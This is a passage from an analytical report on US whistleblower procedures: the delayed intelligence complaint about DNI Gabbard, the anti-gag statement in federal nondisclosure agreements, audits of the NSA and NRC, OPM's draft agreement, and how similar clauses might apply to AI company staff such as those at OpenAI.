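The fullest chronology is in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers to Gabbard's general counsel. Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit that represents people reporting wrongdoing, and its chief lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, had also represented the Ukraine complainant. According to the letter, the employee first sent the ICIG's office a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025, leaving out the most closely held details because it was unclear who would read it. Investigators then asked for the evidence, and the employee supplied it by 21 May.

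The complaint is still secret, but the letter quotes a summary by Christopher Fox, who became ICIG in October 2025. The first allegation was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026) identifies that person as Gabbard. The second was that an agency's general counsel had failed, also for political purposes, to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. The Associated Press took the second allegation to be about Gabbard's own lawyers, but Fox referred to "the responsible IC element", which more naturally means the agency that handled the report.

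Tamara Johnson, then the acting ICIG, finished her review on 4 June, the last day of her 14-day review period. She found that the allegations, if true, would amount to an urgent concern, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. Because she had not found the complaint credible, the employee could use the direct route to the committees. The employee gave notice and asked for directions on the day Johnson's letter arrived, and Johnson's office passed the request to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the same day.

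| Date | Event | Days until 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2025 | The employee first contacts the ICIG's office | 291 |
| 21 May | The employee completes the complaint | 257 |
| 4 June | Johnson ends her review | 243 |
| 6 June | The employee asks for security directions | 241 |
| 9 June | Johnson issues a supplemental finding | 238 |
| 21 November | The lawyers send Gabbard notice and repeat the request | 73 |
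| 4 December | Fox raises the directions with Gabbard in person | 60 |
| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard approves delivery to Congress | 3 |

The April date comes from the Guardian, as relayed in AlterNet's *Gabbard blocked reports of Trump aide's foreign intel contact*. Public accounts of the delay differ because they disagree about when it began. AP's figure of eight months fits a count from May or June. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, wrote that more than nine months had passed since a filing in May, which is right only if the count begins with the April contact. The end date is also slightly uncertain, because Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported that the Gang of Eight got access on 3 February, a day later than Warner and Himes said.

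### Whether the 21-day limit applied

Warner told AP that the law required Congress to receive the complaint within 21 days. Counting from 21 May, that period ended on 11 June, so the Gang of Eight saw the complaint 236 days late. The wait for directions alone took more than eleven times the 21 days meant for the whole procedure.

ODNI replied that the 21-day period did not apply to this complaint. Its general counsel, Jack Dever, wrote that the law sets no timeline for security directions when an inspector general has not found a complaint credible. Whistleblower Aid conceded that this might be "technically correct", but argued that no reasonable person would read the law as allowing an indefinite wait.

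Dever was right about the directions, but the statute's wording also supported Warner, since on a literal reading the DNI must forward even complaints that an inspector general has not found credible. But the duty to send a complaint to the DNI arises when the inspector general makes a finding on credibility, and Johnson had not made one by 4 June. Five days later, she made a finding on the credibility of the first allegation. From then on, ODNI had little basis in the statute for claiming that it did not have to forward the complaint.

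### Waiting for the accused official

ODNI had disputed the urgency of a complaint in 2019, but it could not do so this time because only the inspector general could now make that decision. The rule worked as intended even when the inspector general changed. Fox, the new inspector general, wrote that he would not have called the complaint urgent but had to respect his predecessor's lawful determination.

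The delay came instead at a step for which Congress had set no deadline. Every request the employee made for directions went through the ICIG's office to ODNI's acting general counsel, Charles Newman, and then to Gabbard. The complaint accused Gabbard, and Newman worked for her. The statute names no substitute, so the employee could not ask anyone else.

According to Fox, his office's acting counsel asked ODNI about the directions at least monthly from June. At a meeting on 4 December, Gabbard told him that Newman had never informed her that the directions were outstanding and that she had received no request from the ICIG's office. Her account may be true, because the monthly requests went to Newman and no public document shows that he passed them on. The lawyers addressed their 21 November notice to Gabbard but sent it through the ICIG, so she may not have seen it before the meeting.

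If Newman did keep the matter from her, his silence accounts for 181 of the 241 days. The other 60 came after Fox told her. She promised him the directions "as soon as practicable" and gave final approval for delivery 57 days later. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Tie to Whistleblower Report Tulsi Hid in Safe Busted* reports that she later posted that she had taken "immediate action", a claim that is hard to reconcile with those dates.

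The employee's position would have been the same whether Gabbard was obstructing the complaint or her staff had mislaid it. Whistleblower Aid concluded that she was deliberately obstructing its client. The published letters do not prove that, and the procedure did not require anyone to establish whether she was. An official who wanted to block a complaint could do so by leaving the request with a subordinate.

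Fox gave the committees other reasons for the delay: the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that October and the handover from Johnson to him. The request was already almost four months old when the shutdown began. The handover may have slowed the ICIG's office, but ODNI was responsible for answering the request.

The sensitivity of the material is a better explanation. Fox wrote that the intelligence behind the complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case. Only one earlier complaint, in 2020, had needed hand delivery to Congress. Security directions were therefore necessary. But Fox also wrote that the agency behind the intelligence had longstanding rules for sharing such material, normally by briefing the Gang of Eight orally. So officials had a method to start from in June, even if they had to adapt it for a written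 complaint and a witness.

ODNI partly blamed the employee for the difficulty. Dever wrote that the complaint was so highly classified because the employee had taken the "unprecedented step" of putting the intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers replied that the form contained no such material and that the investigators had asked for it later. The form is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dispute should not have affected the outcome, since Congress designed the procedure for people whose evidence is classified.

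*Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) quoted Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, as denying any delay. But the next day Gabbard's office released Fox's letter, which explained the delay at length.

### Access for eight people, none for the complainant

On 2 February, Fox wrote that he would deliver the complaint to the Gang of Eight by hand. They could read it but had to return it and could not take notes. ODNI said this met its obligations to Congress.

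The lawyers disagreed, because the law lets an employee submit a complaint to "either or both" of the intelligence committees, which are much larger than the Gang of Eight. Only two of the Senate committee's 17 voting members, Warner and the Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, are in the group. The employee also thought that Fox had misdescribed the complaint and wanted to explain it in person. Members could learn more by questioning the employee than by reading a redacted document for a few minutes.

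Until ODNI admitted him to the matter, Bakaj also had to argue for a complaint whose classified contents his client could not show him. In Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), sent on 3 February, he said that he was eligible for Top Secret access and asked ODNI to admit him. He also wrote that he had just learned that ODNI had given directions to the ICIG, though none had reached the employee. These were probably instructions for delivering the document.

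Bakaj warned that if he did not receive directions by 6 February, he would give the committees an unclassified briefing on the 9th. ODNI's reply reached him at 9:01 that morning. Dever maintained that the employee could tell Congress that the complaint existed but could not reveal its contents. This confuses the right to mention a complaint's existence with the separate right to submit its contents after getting directions. The second right would be pointless if ODNI's reading were correct.

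Bakaj waited. In Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), he told the committees that he was still seeking directions and asked for their help. His caution was sensible, given the penalties for guessing wrongly about what is classified. Two days later he gave ODNI a deadline of 13 February and threatened to sue. The bar on judicial review of the DNI's actions would have made a lawsuit difficult, though he could have argued that ignoring a request is not an action.

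Johnson's office could have told the committees that it had an unresolved dispute with the DNI, as Michael Atkinson did in 2019, but it does not appear to have done so publicly. Warner said the Gang of Eight negotiated with Gabbard for six months, so its members may have known about the complaint by August, half a year before they read it.

### What the inspectors general found

Gabbard's office and the lawyers each gave an incomplete account of what Johnson decided. Gabbard's office said an inspector general had found the complaint not credible, while the lawyers wrote that the ICIG's office had been unable to reach a determination.

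On 4 June she found that she could not determine whether the allegations appeared credible. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. ODNI's description is therefore accurate only for the first allegation, and the lawyers' description was accurate only until 9 June.

The lawyers say nobody told the employee about the second finding until Fox's letter of February 2026. That was a serious lapse, although the three-day notice rule does not mention supplemental findings. Bakaj knew of the second finding when he wrote to the committees on 9 February, but he described only the earlier one. According to Fox, the second finding did not legally affect the employee's right to go to Congress.

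Fox agreed with Johnson about the first allegation. He wrote that the employee could not have known why officials had limited the report's distribution and had offered "no evidence beyond his/her own speculation". Officials can have many legitimate reasons to restrict a sensitive report, and an employee who sees only the restriction can easily suspect the wrong one. Fox's doubt is reasonable based on the public evidence, though the new evidence that persuaded Johnson remains secret. His argument does not resolve the second allegation, and eight months after the filing, neither inspector general had determined whether that allegation was credible.

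Critics also questioned the office's independence. On 9 May 2025, between the employee's first contact and the completed complaint, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the office, where he continued to report to her. Coleman said he had found evidence of politicisation by the office's staff. Fox had been a senior adviser to the DNI before his confirmation on 7 October, according to his ODNI biography.

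Mark Greenblatt, a former chair of the council that represents inspectors general, called these arrangements deeply problematic. But in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* (Greenblatt, 2026), he also praised Johnson as fair, objective and above reproach, which makes her finding against the first allegation harder to dismiss. No public evidence shows that Kirk influenced that finding. Fox made the complaint a priority within a day of being sworn in, raised it with Gabbard and told Congress about the unanswered requests. A loyalist who wanted to suppress the complaint would probably have done none of this. The appointments were still a mistake, because they gave an employee with a complaint about the DNI good reason to fear that her advisers would read the complaint.

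The Republican chairmen rejected the complaint after seeing it. Cotton called it another attempt by the President's critics to undermine policies they disliked, and Rick Crawford, who chaired the House committee, called the resulting coverage a smear. ODNI called the attacks on Gabbard "politically motivated", according to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). The employee may well have had political motives, which would be a reason to check the evidence carefully, but whether an agency's lawyers failed to report a crime does not depend on those motives.

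### Executive privilege over the evidence

The Gang of Eight read a heavily redacted copy. The Independent reported that, according to Fox's letter, the White House had reviewed the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege. Members of the group then asked for the intelligence report that the complaint was based on. According to AlterNet, citing the Wall Street Journal, Democratic staff learned in an email on 13 February that they would not receive an unredacted version because of a claim of privilege over "portions" of the intelligence.

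The Journal also reported that the National Security Agency had written the report in early 2025 about a conversation in which two foreign nationals discussed Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this because they had not seen the unredacted report.

Warner and Himes objected in a letter of 24 February, reproduced in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). They called the claim of executive privilege unprecedented for an intelligence report of this type, which the agencies have long given to the committees. They argued that the privilege typically protects the deliberations and communications of the President and senior advisers, that Kushner was not a senior official, and that agencies routinely mask the names of Americans in such reports. They asked whether Trump had asserted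 the privilege himself and, if not, who had.

If the press accounts are right, their objection to the privilege claim is strong, because two foreigners talking about a President's relative are not advising the President. The withheld portions might contain something else, such as an account of White House discussions, which could justify a narrower claim. But nobody had publicly explained what the privilege covered. Their question about who had asserted it also matters, because the privilege belongs to the President, and an agency that invokes it without a presidential decision is just refusing to hand over a document.

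Withholding the report had a larger effect than withholding an ordinary exhibit would, because the first allegation was that someone had restricted this report for political reasons. A committee cannot judge whether the restriction was justified without knowing what the report contained. The Democrats therefore could not establish that the employee was right, and Cotton and Crawford had little basis for being sure that the employee was wrong. Gabbard posted that members of Congress had received the "referenced intelligence" along with the complaint, but if so, it was presumably redacted.

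The 1998 procedure gives an employee a way to deliver a complaint, but it does not require the executive branch to produce the documents that would prove or disprove it. In 2019 Trump ended the argument over privilege by releasing the record of his call, but Congress had no comparable release in February 2026.

### After February 2026

The letter of 24 February appears to be the latest public statement about the security directions. By then the employee had waited 263 days. No later public account shows that the employee or the lawyers received directions, or that either committee met the employee.

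Gabbard's last day as DNI was 18 June 2026, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026). An acting director followed, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as her successor on 28 July by 51 votes to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). The duty to give directions belongs to the office, so Clayton could now give them without ruling on a complaint about himself.

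Congress has also considered changing the rule. Under section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's draft of the intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the employee would no longer need directions from the DNI if the DNI had not provided them within seven calendar days of receiving the employee's statement and notice. The DNI could then no longer block a complaint by doing nothing. This would do more for the employee than the seven-day deadline described in the committee's report. If this had been the law in 2025, and the request of 6 June had counted as the required statement, the employee could have approached the committees after 13 June.

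The section still has weaknesses. It amends the statutes for the ICIG and the CIA but not the general statute, so an NSA analyst who complained to the Defense Department's inspector general could still wait indefinitely for directions. It sets no standard for the directions, so a DNI could answer on the seventh day with conditions nobody could meet. Employees who never receive directions would also have to work out how to discuss highly classified material safely, probably with help from the committees' own security staff.

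Senator Ron Wyden proposed a further amendment on whistleblowers when the committee considered the bill on 20 May. It failed 8 to 9, with every Republican opposed.

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, and Himes will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He plans to investigate how the intelligence agencies have been treated under Trump, including what he calls retaliatory firings. As chairman, he will be able to ask Clayton the unanswered questions from his February letter and to schedule a hearing for the complainant if the directions arrive.

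## The whistleblower statement in government nondisclosure agreements

Someone with classified evidence of wrongdoing may start by rereading the nondisclosure agreement they signed to get access, which must contain the anti-gag statement about whistleblower rights. Congress has made this a condition of federal spending almost every year since 1988, and in 2012 it wrote the requirement into permanent law for most agencies. Agencies do not always comply. In August 2026 the NSA's inspector general reported on five agreements the agency had written itself and found that none contained the current text. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a new agreement that would cover almost all the non-public information civil servants handle.

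### A yearly spending condition and a permanent law

Senator Chuck Grassley has added the requirement to appropriations laws since the late 1980s, according to the Office of Special Counsel (2017). His amendment bars agencies from spending money on a nondisclosure agreement that lacks the statement.

The 2026 version is section 743 in Division E of Public Law 119-75. President Trump signed that law on 3 February 2026, and it covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law*, 2026). Congress must therefore renew the condition regularly, either in a new funding law or in a stopgap that continues the old terms.

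The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 made the statement a permanent requirement, in section 2302(b)(13) of Title 5. Officials who can take or influence personnel decisions may not implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement without it, as the Office of Special Counsel's *Nondisclosure Forms, Policies & Agreements* explains. The Act also classed the enforcement of a nondisclosure agreement as a personnel action, so an employee whose agency uses an agreement to punish a protected report can challenge this as she would a demotion.

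The permanent version doesn't cover the intelligence agencies. The requirement binds the NSA only through appropriations law, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026). The employees most likely to hold classified evidence therefore depend on the version that Congress could drop by leaving it out of a funding bill.

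| | Section 743 (2026) | Section 2302(b)(13) and related provisions (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Tied to annual funding | Permanent |
| Applies to the NSA | Yes | No |
| Effect if the statement is missing | No federal money may go towards implementing or enforcing the agreement | An official who enforces the agreement commits a prohibited personnel practice, and the agreement has no force where it conflicts with the statement |
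| Older agreements | Still enforceable if they met the rules in force when the person signed | Still enforceable against current staff if the agency has notified them of the statement |

Grassley's latest bill would not change this for intelligence staff. The U.S. Senate's *Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026* (2026) would add a few words to the definition of the agencies that section 2302 covers, but in the clause on government corporations. It would not amend the separate clause that excludes the intelligence agencies.

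### What the statement preserves

In the text that the U.S. Congress enacted for 2026, the statement is two sentences long. The first declares that the agreement does not "supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" the rights and duties that already exist in four areas:

- classified information
- communications to Congress
- reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel of a legal violation, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
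- any other whistleblower protection

The statement's second sentence makes the definitions, rights and penalties in the relevant statutes and executive orders part of the agreement, and gives them priority over it. This probably has more legal effect than the list in the first sentence. If an agency's agreement forbids all contact with Congress but a statute allows some, the statute prevails.

The statement does not create a new channel for disclosure. Suppose an NSA analyst has classified proof that a contractor is overcharging. She may take it to an inspector general because other laws give her that right and her agreement cannot remove it, but she may not give it to a newspaper, because the statement also preserves her duties regarding classified information. The statement would not have helped the employee who waited months for security directions from Tulsi Gabbard, because that obstacle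 came from the procedure for contacting Congress, not from a nondisclosure agreement.

The statement also contains no instructions for reporting. It lists Congress, inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel, but omits the fact that a complaint to Congress must normally go through an inspector general first. An analyst who took "communications to Congress" as permission to call a senator's office about a classified programme could lose her clearance.

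The statement only preserves existing rights, so it does little for people who have none. This limits how useful it would be for AI companies to copy it into their contracts.

### When the statement is missing

An agency that wants to discipline an employee for breaking an agreement that lacks the statement needs a security officer to investigate and a lawyer to draft the charges. Both are paid with appropriated money, so section 743 bars them from working on the case. It also bars using that money to implement the agreement, which presumably includes asking new staff to sign it.

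The rule is severe on paper, but section 743 assigns no one to enforce it, sets no fine, and gives the employee no right to sue. An employee could raise the missing statement as a defence after the agency has acted against her, or an inspector general could report the omission.

A defective agreement also doesn't free anyone to disclose secrets, because the Espionage Act and the rules on classified information apply whether or not the agreement is enforceable. The agency would lose only the penalties that depend on the contract.

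Congress tried to avoid making large numbers of people re-sign older agreements. According to the text of the 2012 Act reproduced by PEER, a group that supports public employees who work on the environment, an agency could keep enforcing those agreements under certain conditions, chiefly that it give notice of the statement. The National Endowment for the Arts' notice, *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, applies the statement to all government agreements with current and former federal employees, including agreements made before the Act took effect on 27 December 2012.

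### Intelligence workers outside the government

Section 743 has a looser rule for people who work on intelligence activities without being government employees, such as a contractor's engineers. Their agreements may replace the standard statement with terms suited to the particular activity. The agreements must at least forbid disclosing classified information without specific authorisation, and must make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress, or to an authorised official of an executive agency or the Justice Department, that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law".

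This is much narrower than the standard text. It leaves out waste, abuse of authority and danger to the public, and it covers reports of illegality only when the violation is substantial. If an AI company's engineer discovered while working on an NSA contract that a model was dangerous but broke no law, nothing in such an agreement would clearly permit the engineer to report it.

The engineer's legal rights may be wider than the agreement suggests, because the 2018 protection for contractors' employees also covers reports to an inspector general about danger. Someone who relied on the agreement alone could wrongly conclude that the law did not protect such a report. Congress could remove this risk by requiring the standard statement for everyone. This seems unlikely to expose any secret, since the statement contains no operational detail and preserves every duty to protect classified information.

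A neighbouring provision, section 742, bars federal contracts with a company that requires staff who want to report fraud, waste or abuse to sign an internal agreement preventing them from lawfully telling federal investigators.

### Five NSA agreements, none with the current text

The NSA evaluation, dated 18 August 2026, began after Grassley asked inspectors general across the government whether their agencies complied. The whistleblower coordinator in the NSA inspector general's office made a first assessment and told the agency and Congress about possible failures. The coordinator later found that the NSA had not made the necessary changes, so the office opened a formal evaluation.

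From August 2025 to February 2026, evaluators interviewed staff from the NSA's legal, security, policy and operations offices. They asked for a list of the agreements that the NSA had written, but the agency had no such list, and no office was responsible for all the agreements. The NSA supplied 11 policy documents that contained the word "nondisclosure", but none explained how to write an agreement or included the statement. The evaluators then searched the agency's files for terms such as "NDA" and read what they found.

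| Document | Number | Whistleblower text |
|---|---|---|
| SF 312 and Form 4414, which the NSA uses but did not write | 2 | Current statement |
| The NSA's Security Agreement for new employees | 1 | Some whistleblower language, but not the current statement |
| Other agreements that the NSA wrote | 4 | None |
| Documents without the title of a nondisclosure agreement that implied a duty of secrecy | 5 | Required statement missing |
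| Template for electronic access to compartmented programmes | 1 | Required statement missing |

The four agreements without the statement included forms for people who supervise tests and for members of an advisory board that was inactive at the time. Government Executive's *Watchdog* reported that most of the NSA's agreements lacked the required text. That is true of the agreements the evaluators found, but nobody can calculate the share of all NSA agreements without a list of them. The evaluation also excluded agreements used only for non-employees, so it gives no count for contractors.

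The practical harm is smaller than a score of zero out of five suggests. When new employees sign the defective Security Agreement, they also sign SF 312 and Form 4414, which governs access to sensitive compartmented information, and both forms contain the correct statement. The NSA also has a whistleblower policy and requires its employees to take annual training on how to make a protected disclosure.

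The template is a more serious problem. Offices use it to write short briefings for people about to enter a compartmented programme, and a person's electronic acknowledgement of the briefing serves as the nondisclosure agreement. During the interviews, two NSA specialists opened briefings from their own offices and saw that the statement was missing. An employee may read such a briefing years after signing SF 312, and it concerns the type of programme for which Russell Tice could find no one in Congress cleared to hear him. Employees in that position are the most likely to believe, wrongly, that the programme's secrecy rules forbid any report.

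The evaluators did not count it as a failure when an agreement left the Office of Special Counsel out of its list of recipients, because that office has no jurisdiction over disclosures of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information.

The NSA agreed to all three recommendations, which were to create a process for keeping the text current, name someone responsible, and correct the existing documents. The inspector general had concluded that the NSA was breaking a law that forbids spending money on the defective agreements, but did not recommend that the agency stop using or enforcing them in the meantime. If an agency's own inspector general treats a breach as a matter of revising forms, the spending ban is unlikely to deter managers.

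### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's repairs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power plants, had similar failures under the permanent law. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the agency had never told employees hired before the 2012 Act about their rights, although the law required it to. The statement was also missing from the agency's security acknowledgement form and from agreements with other federal agencies.

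The NRC fixed all of these problems. On 20 December 2024, nearly 12 years after the Act took effect, it emailed the 1,379 affected employees. In April 2025 it issued guidance that led its offices to send agreements to the agency's lawyers before using them. Revising the form took longest. Staff asked for the change in November 2024, and the new version appeared on 30 December 2025, after a public notice and approval by the White House budget office.

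The NRC's 13-month delay in adding a paragraph to a form is discouraging, but its experience also suggests that the problem is mostly administrative. The NRC was able to identify the affected employees and the defective form, whereas the NSA will first have to find its agreements.

### OPM's draft agreement

On 27 May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) asked for comments on a standard nondisclosure agreement for new and existing federal employees. It would cover "Confidential Government Information", which OPM defines as all non-public, confidential or proprietary information. Examples include internal agency operations, personnel matters, procurement and documents about decisions not yet made. Each agency could choose whether to use the form. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* reports that the agreement would bind people for five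 years after they left government and require them to tell their agency about other people's disclosures.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave leaks as its main reason for the nondisclosure agreement, citing disclosures of planned immigration raids, advance word to newspapers of the US raid on Venezuela, and the release of personal details of about 4,500 immigration enforcement employees. It also cited leaks of draft personnel rules and of the Supreme Court's draft abortion decision in 2022. In *OPM Prepares NDA for Federal Employees Handling Sensitive Information*, OPM director Scott Kupor argued that private companies routinely require such agreements and that the government should not have a lower standard. OPM maintained that the form would create no new restrictions and would preserve whistleblower rights.

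Some of these leaks plainly put people in danger, but existing law already covers the worst of them. Plans for a secret military raid would normally be classified, and the Privacy Act restricts the release of employees' personal records. Signing another form seems unlikely to stop a person willing to break those laws. The new form would matter more for the draft personnel rules, whose disclosure embarrassed officials but endangered nobody.

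Employees would also have less choice about the form than agencies. A separate Office of Personnel Management (OPM) rule took effect on 30 July 2026. It lets OPM remove employees in the main civil service for conduct after they were hired and bar them from jobs across the government, according to OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026). Government Executive (2026) reported that this conduct includes refusing to sign a nondisclosure agreement. An employee could still appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but OPM had proposed to hear such appeals itself.

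### Objections to the draft

OPM received more than 30,000 comments on the proposed governmentwide NDA, according to *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026). Critics from both parties, including Grassley, worried that the NDA would deter employees from reporting misconduct, according to Government Executive's article on the NSA evaluation.

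The wording of the draft's whistleblower text is a problem even if one accepts OPM's aims. In a comment published by Protect Democracy (2026), a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, a coalition points out that the draft does not list the Office of Special Counsel as a permitted recipient. That omission could be excusable at an intelligence agency such as the NSA, where employees can go to the inspector general instead. For ordinary civil servants, the Office of Special Counsel is one of the main places to take a complaint, and both the 2012 Act and section 743 require agreements to name it. If OPM issued the form unchanged, agencies probably could not lawfully spend money on it.

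The coalition's most important objection is that the draft makes disclosure depend on permission. The law protects most federal employees who disclose unclassified information about wrongdoing to anyone, including a reporter, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation does not count as such a prohibition. The draft reverses this by forbidding every disclosure that law or agency policy has not authorised, and it refers to clearance by an "Authorized Agency Official". The conflict is greater for reports to Congress, inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel, because the law protects many of them even when another statute would prohibit the disclosure.

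OPM's draft expressly preserves whistleblower rights, and those rights should prevail in court. But an employee would have to work out for herself that the clause preserving her rights overrides the one requiring authorisation. With her job at stake, she might reasonably keep quiet. The coalition asked OPM to withdraw the draft or at least state that protected disclosures need no permission. If OPM intends to preserve whistleblower rights, that statement would only make its intention clearer.

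The coalition also argues that the draft violates the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. This argument is less certain because, as the coalition acknowledges in a footnote, the Supreme Court has not applied its full prior-restraint test to speech by government employees, though in 1995 it struck down a broad ban on paying them for speeches and articles. The argument that the definition is too broad is easier to accept, since "internal agency operations" could include almost anything that happens in an office.

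Other critics were concerned about particular audiences:

- **The press.** David Colapinto, quoted in the National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Opposes OPM's Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026), argued that employees often have to contact reporters because the government ignores their complaints.
- **Congress.** In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Van Hollen, Colleagues Press Trump Administration to Reverse Course* (2026), more than 15 senators joined Warner and Chris Van Hollen in objecting that employees would be unsure of their duty to inform Congress.
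- **State governments.** The Virginia Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 13 other states and the District of Columbia warned that the agreement would disrupt routine communication between federal and state agencies.

### A right to sue, and the draft's present status

Representatives Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam, both Virginia Democrats, responded with the Federal Worker Protection Act, H.R. 10198. The bill would let employees sue in federal district court if an agency punished them under a nondisclosure agreement for a protected disclosure (Government Executive, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, September 2026). Employees must currently go through an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and then the Merit Systems Protection Board, before they can reach an appeals court.

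The bill would also require agencies to print a notice of whistleblower rights next to every signature line, where signers would see it. According to FedManager, the Office of Special Counsel would have 60 days to review each template before use, and an inspector general would have to certify it. A public registry would list every agreement in use. The NSA did not keep such a list even internally, so its inspector general had to search the agency's files for the word "NDA".

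The bill went to the House Oversight Committee. In November, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Greg Landsman introduced a simpler one, which would bar OPM from spending federal money to finalise or implement its agreement. OPM had still not issued a final version of the agreement by 16 November, when Wagner (2026) reported on the second bill in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next House, which Democrats will control.

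## Adapting the statement to AI employment contracts

The government's anti-gag statement only preserves existing rights, so copying it into an AI company's confidentiality agreement would change little. But a company owns its trade secrets, so it can permit staff to show them to officials even where no law gives staff that right. A clause written for AI companies could therefore create a right to report, at least for the company's own secrets.

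### From OpenAI's exit agreements to published policies

In May 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Whistleblower Network News, warned that a former employee might breach the terms by telling a friend that an OpenAI research paper was poor. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on possible cancellation. In a letter to Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan objected that the terms silenced people for life.

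That July, the press reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection laws. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the company's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar reports to regulators, and that it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

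OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to go to an outside authority, such as the SEC, Congress or the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. It covers AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards against misuse, and prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith.

The contracts may be stricter than the policy. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures", and cited the technology's implications for national security. The policy also treats taking documents out of the company's systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. An OpenAI engineer could therefore tell a member of Congress that a model is dangerous, but if the danger involved no breach of the law, it is unclear whether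 the engineer could hand over the test logs.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI whistleblower support nonprofit AIWI, still ranks OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no such policy. Anthropic had published a policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, but AIWI notes that its policies on other misconduct were not yet public. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic reported that its internal rules also protect external reporting.

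None of these companies appears to have published its current confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can compare the policies but not the contracts that staff sign.

### Agreements that deter without being enforceable

A court would probably refuse to enforce a contract term that stopped someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but an employee may not know that. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) draws on interviews with officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists thought agreements discourage reports when they are unclear or too restrictive and do not specify permitted channels. They said even unenforceable terms can have this effect, because the people who signed them may not understand the law. Two specialists mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer to find out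 whether a term is enforceable.

This is expert opinion from six organisations that GAO chose by judgement, and "most" means at least four of them. Three of the six, Whistleblower Aid, the Project On Government Oversight and the Government Accountability Project, represent or campaign for whistleblowers. GAO did not survey employees, so the study cannot show how many people keep quiet because of an agreement.

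Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had more direct evidence. Some people had refused to cooperate with an investigation, or had limited what they said, because of a nondisclosure agreement. Others talked only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

### Rules that already limit private agreements

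Federal law already restricts confidentiality agreements in the private sector, but each rule covers only some reports.

| Rule | Reports it covers | What the company must do | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret notice, section 1833(b)(3) of Title 18 | Suspected violations of law, reported in confidence to an official or a lawyer | Give notice of the immunity in the agreement, or refer there to a policy document | No exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee who did not get the notice |
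| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations, reported to the SEC | Do nothing to impede the report | SEC penalties |
| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause 52.203-19 | Waste, fraud or abuse related to a government contract, reported to federal investigators | Impose no agreement that restricts the report, and tell staff that older restrictions no longer apply | Loss of federal money |

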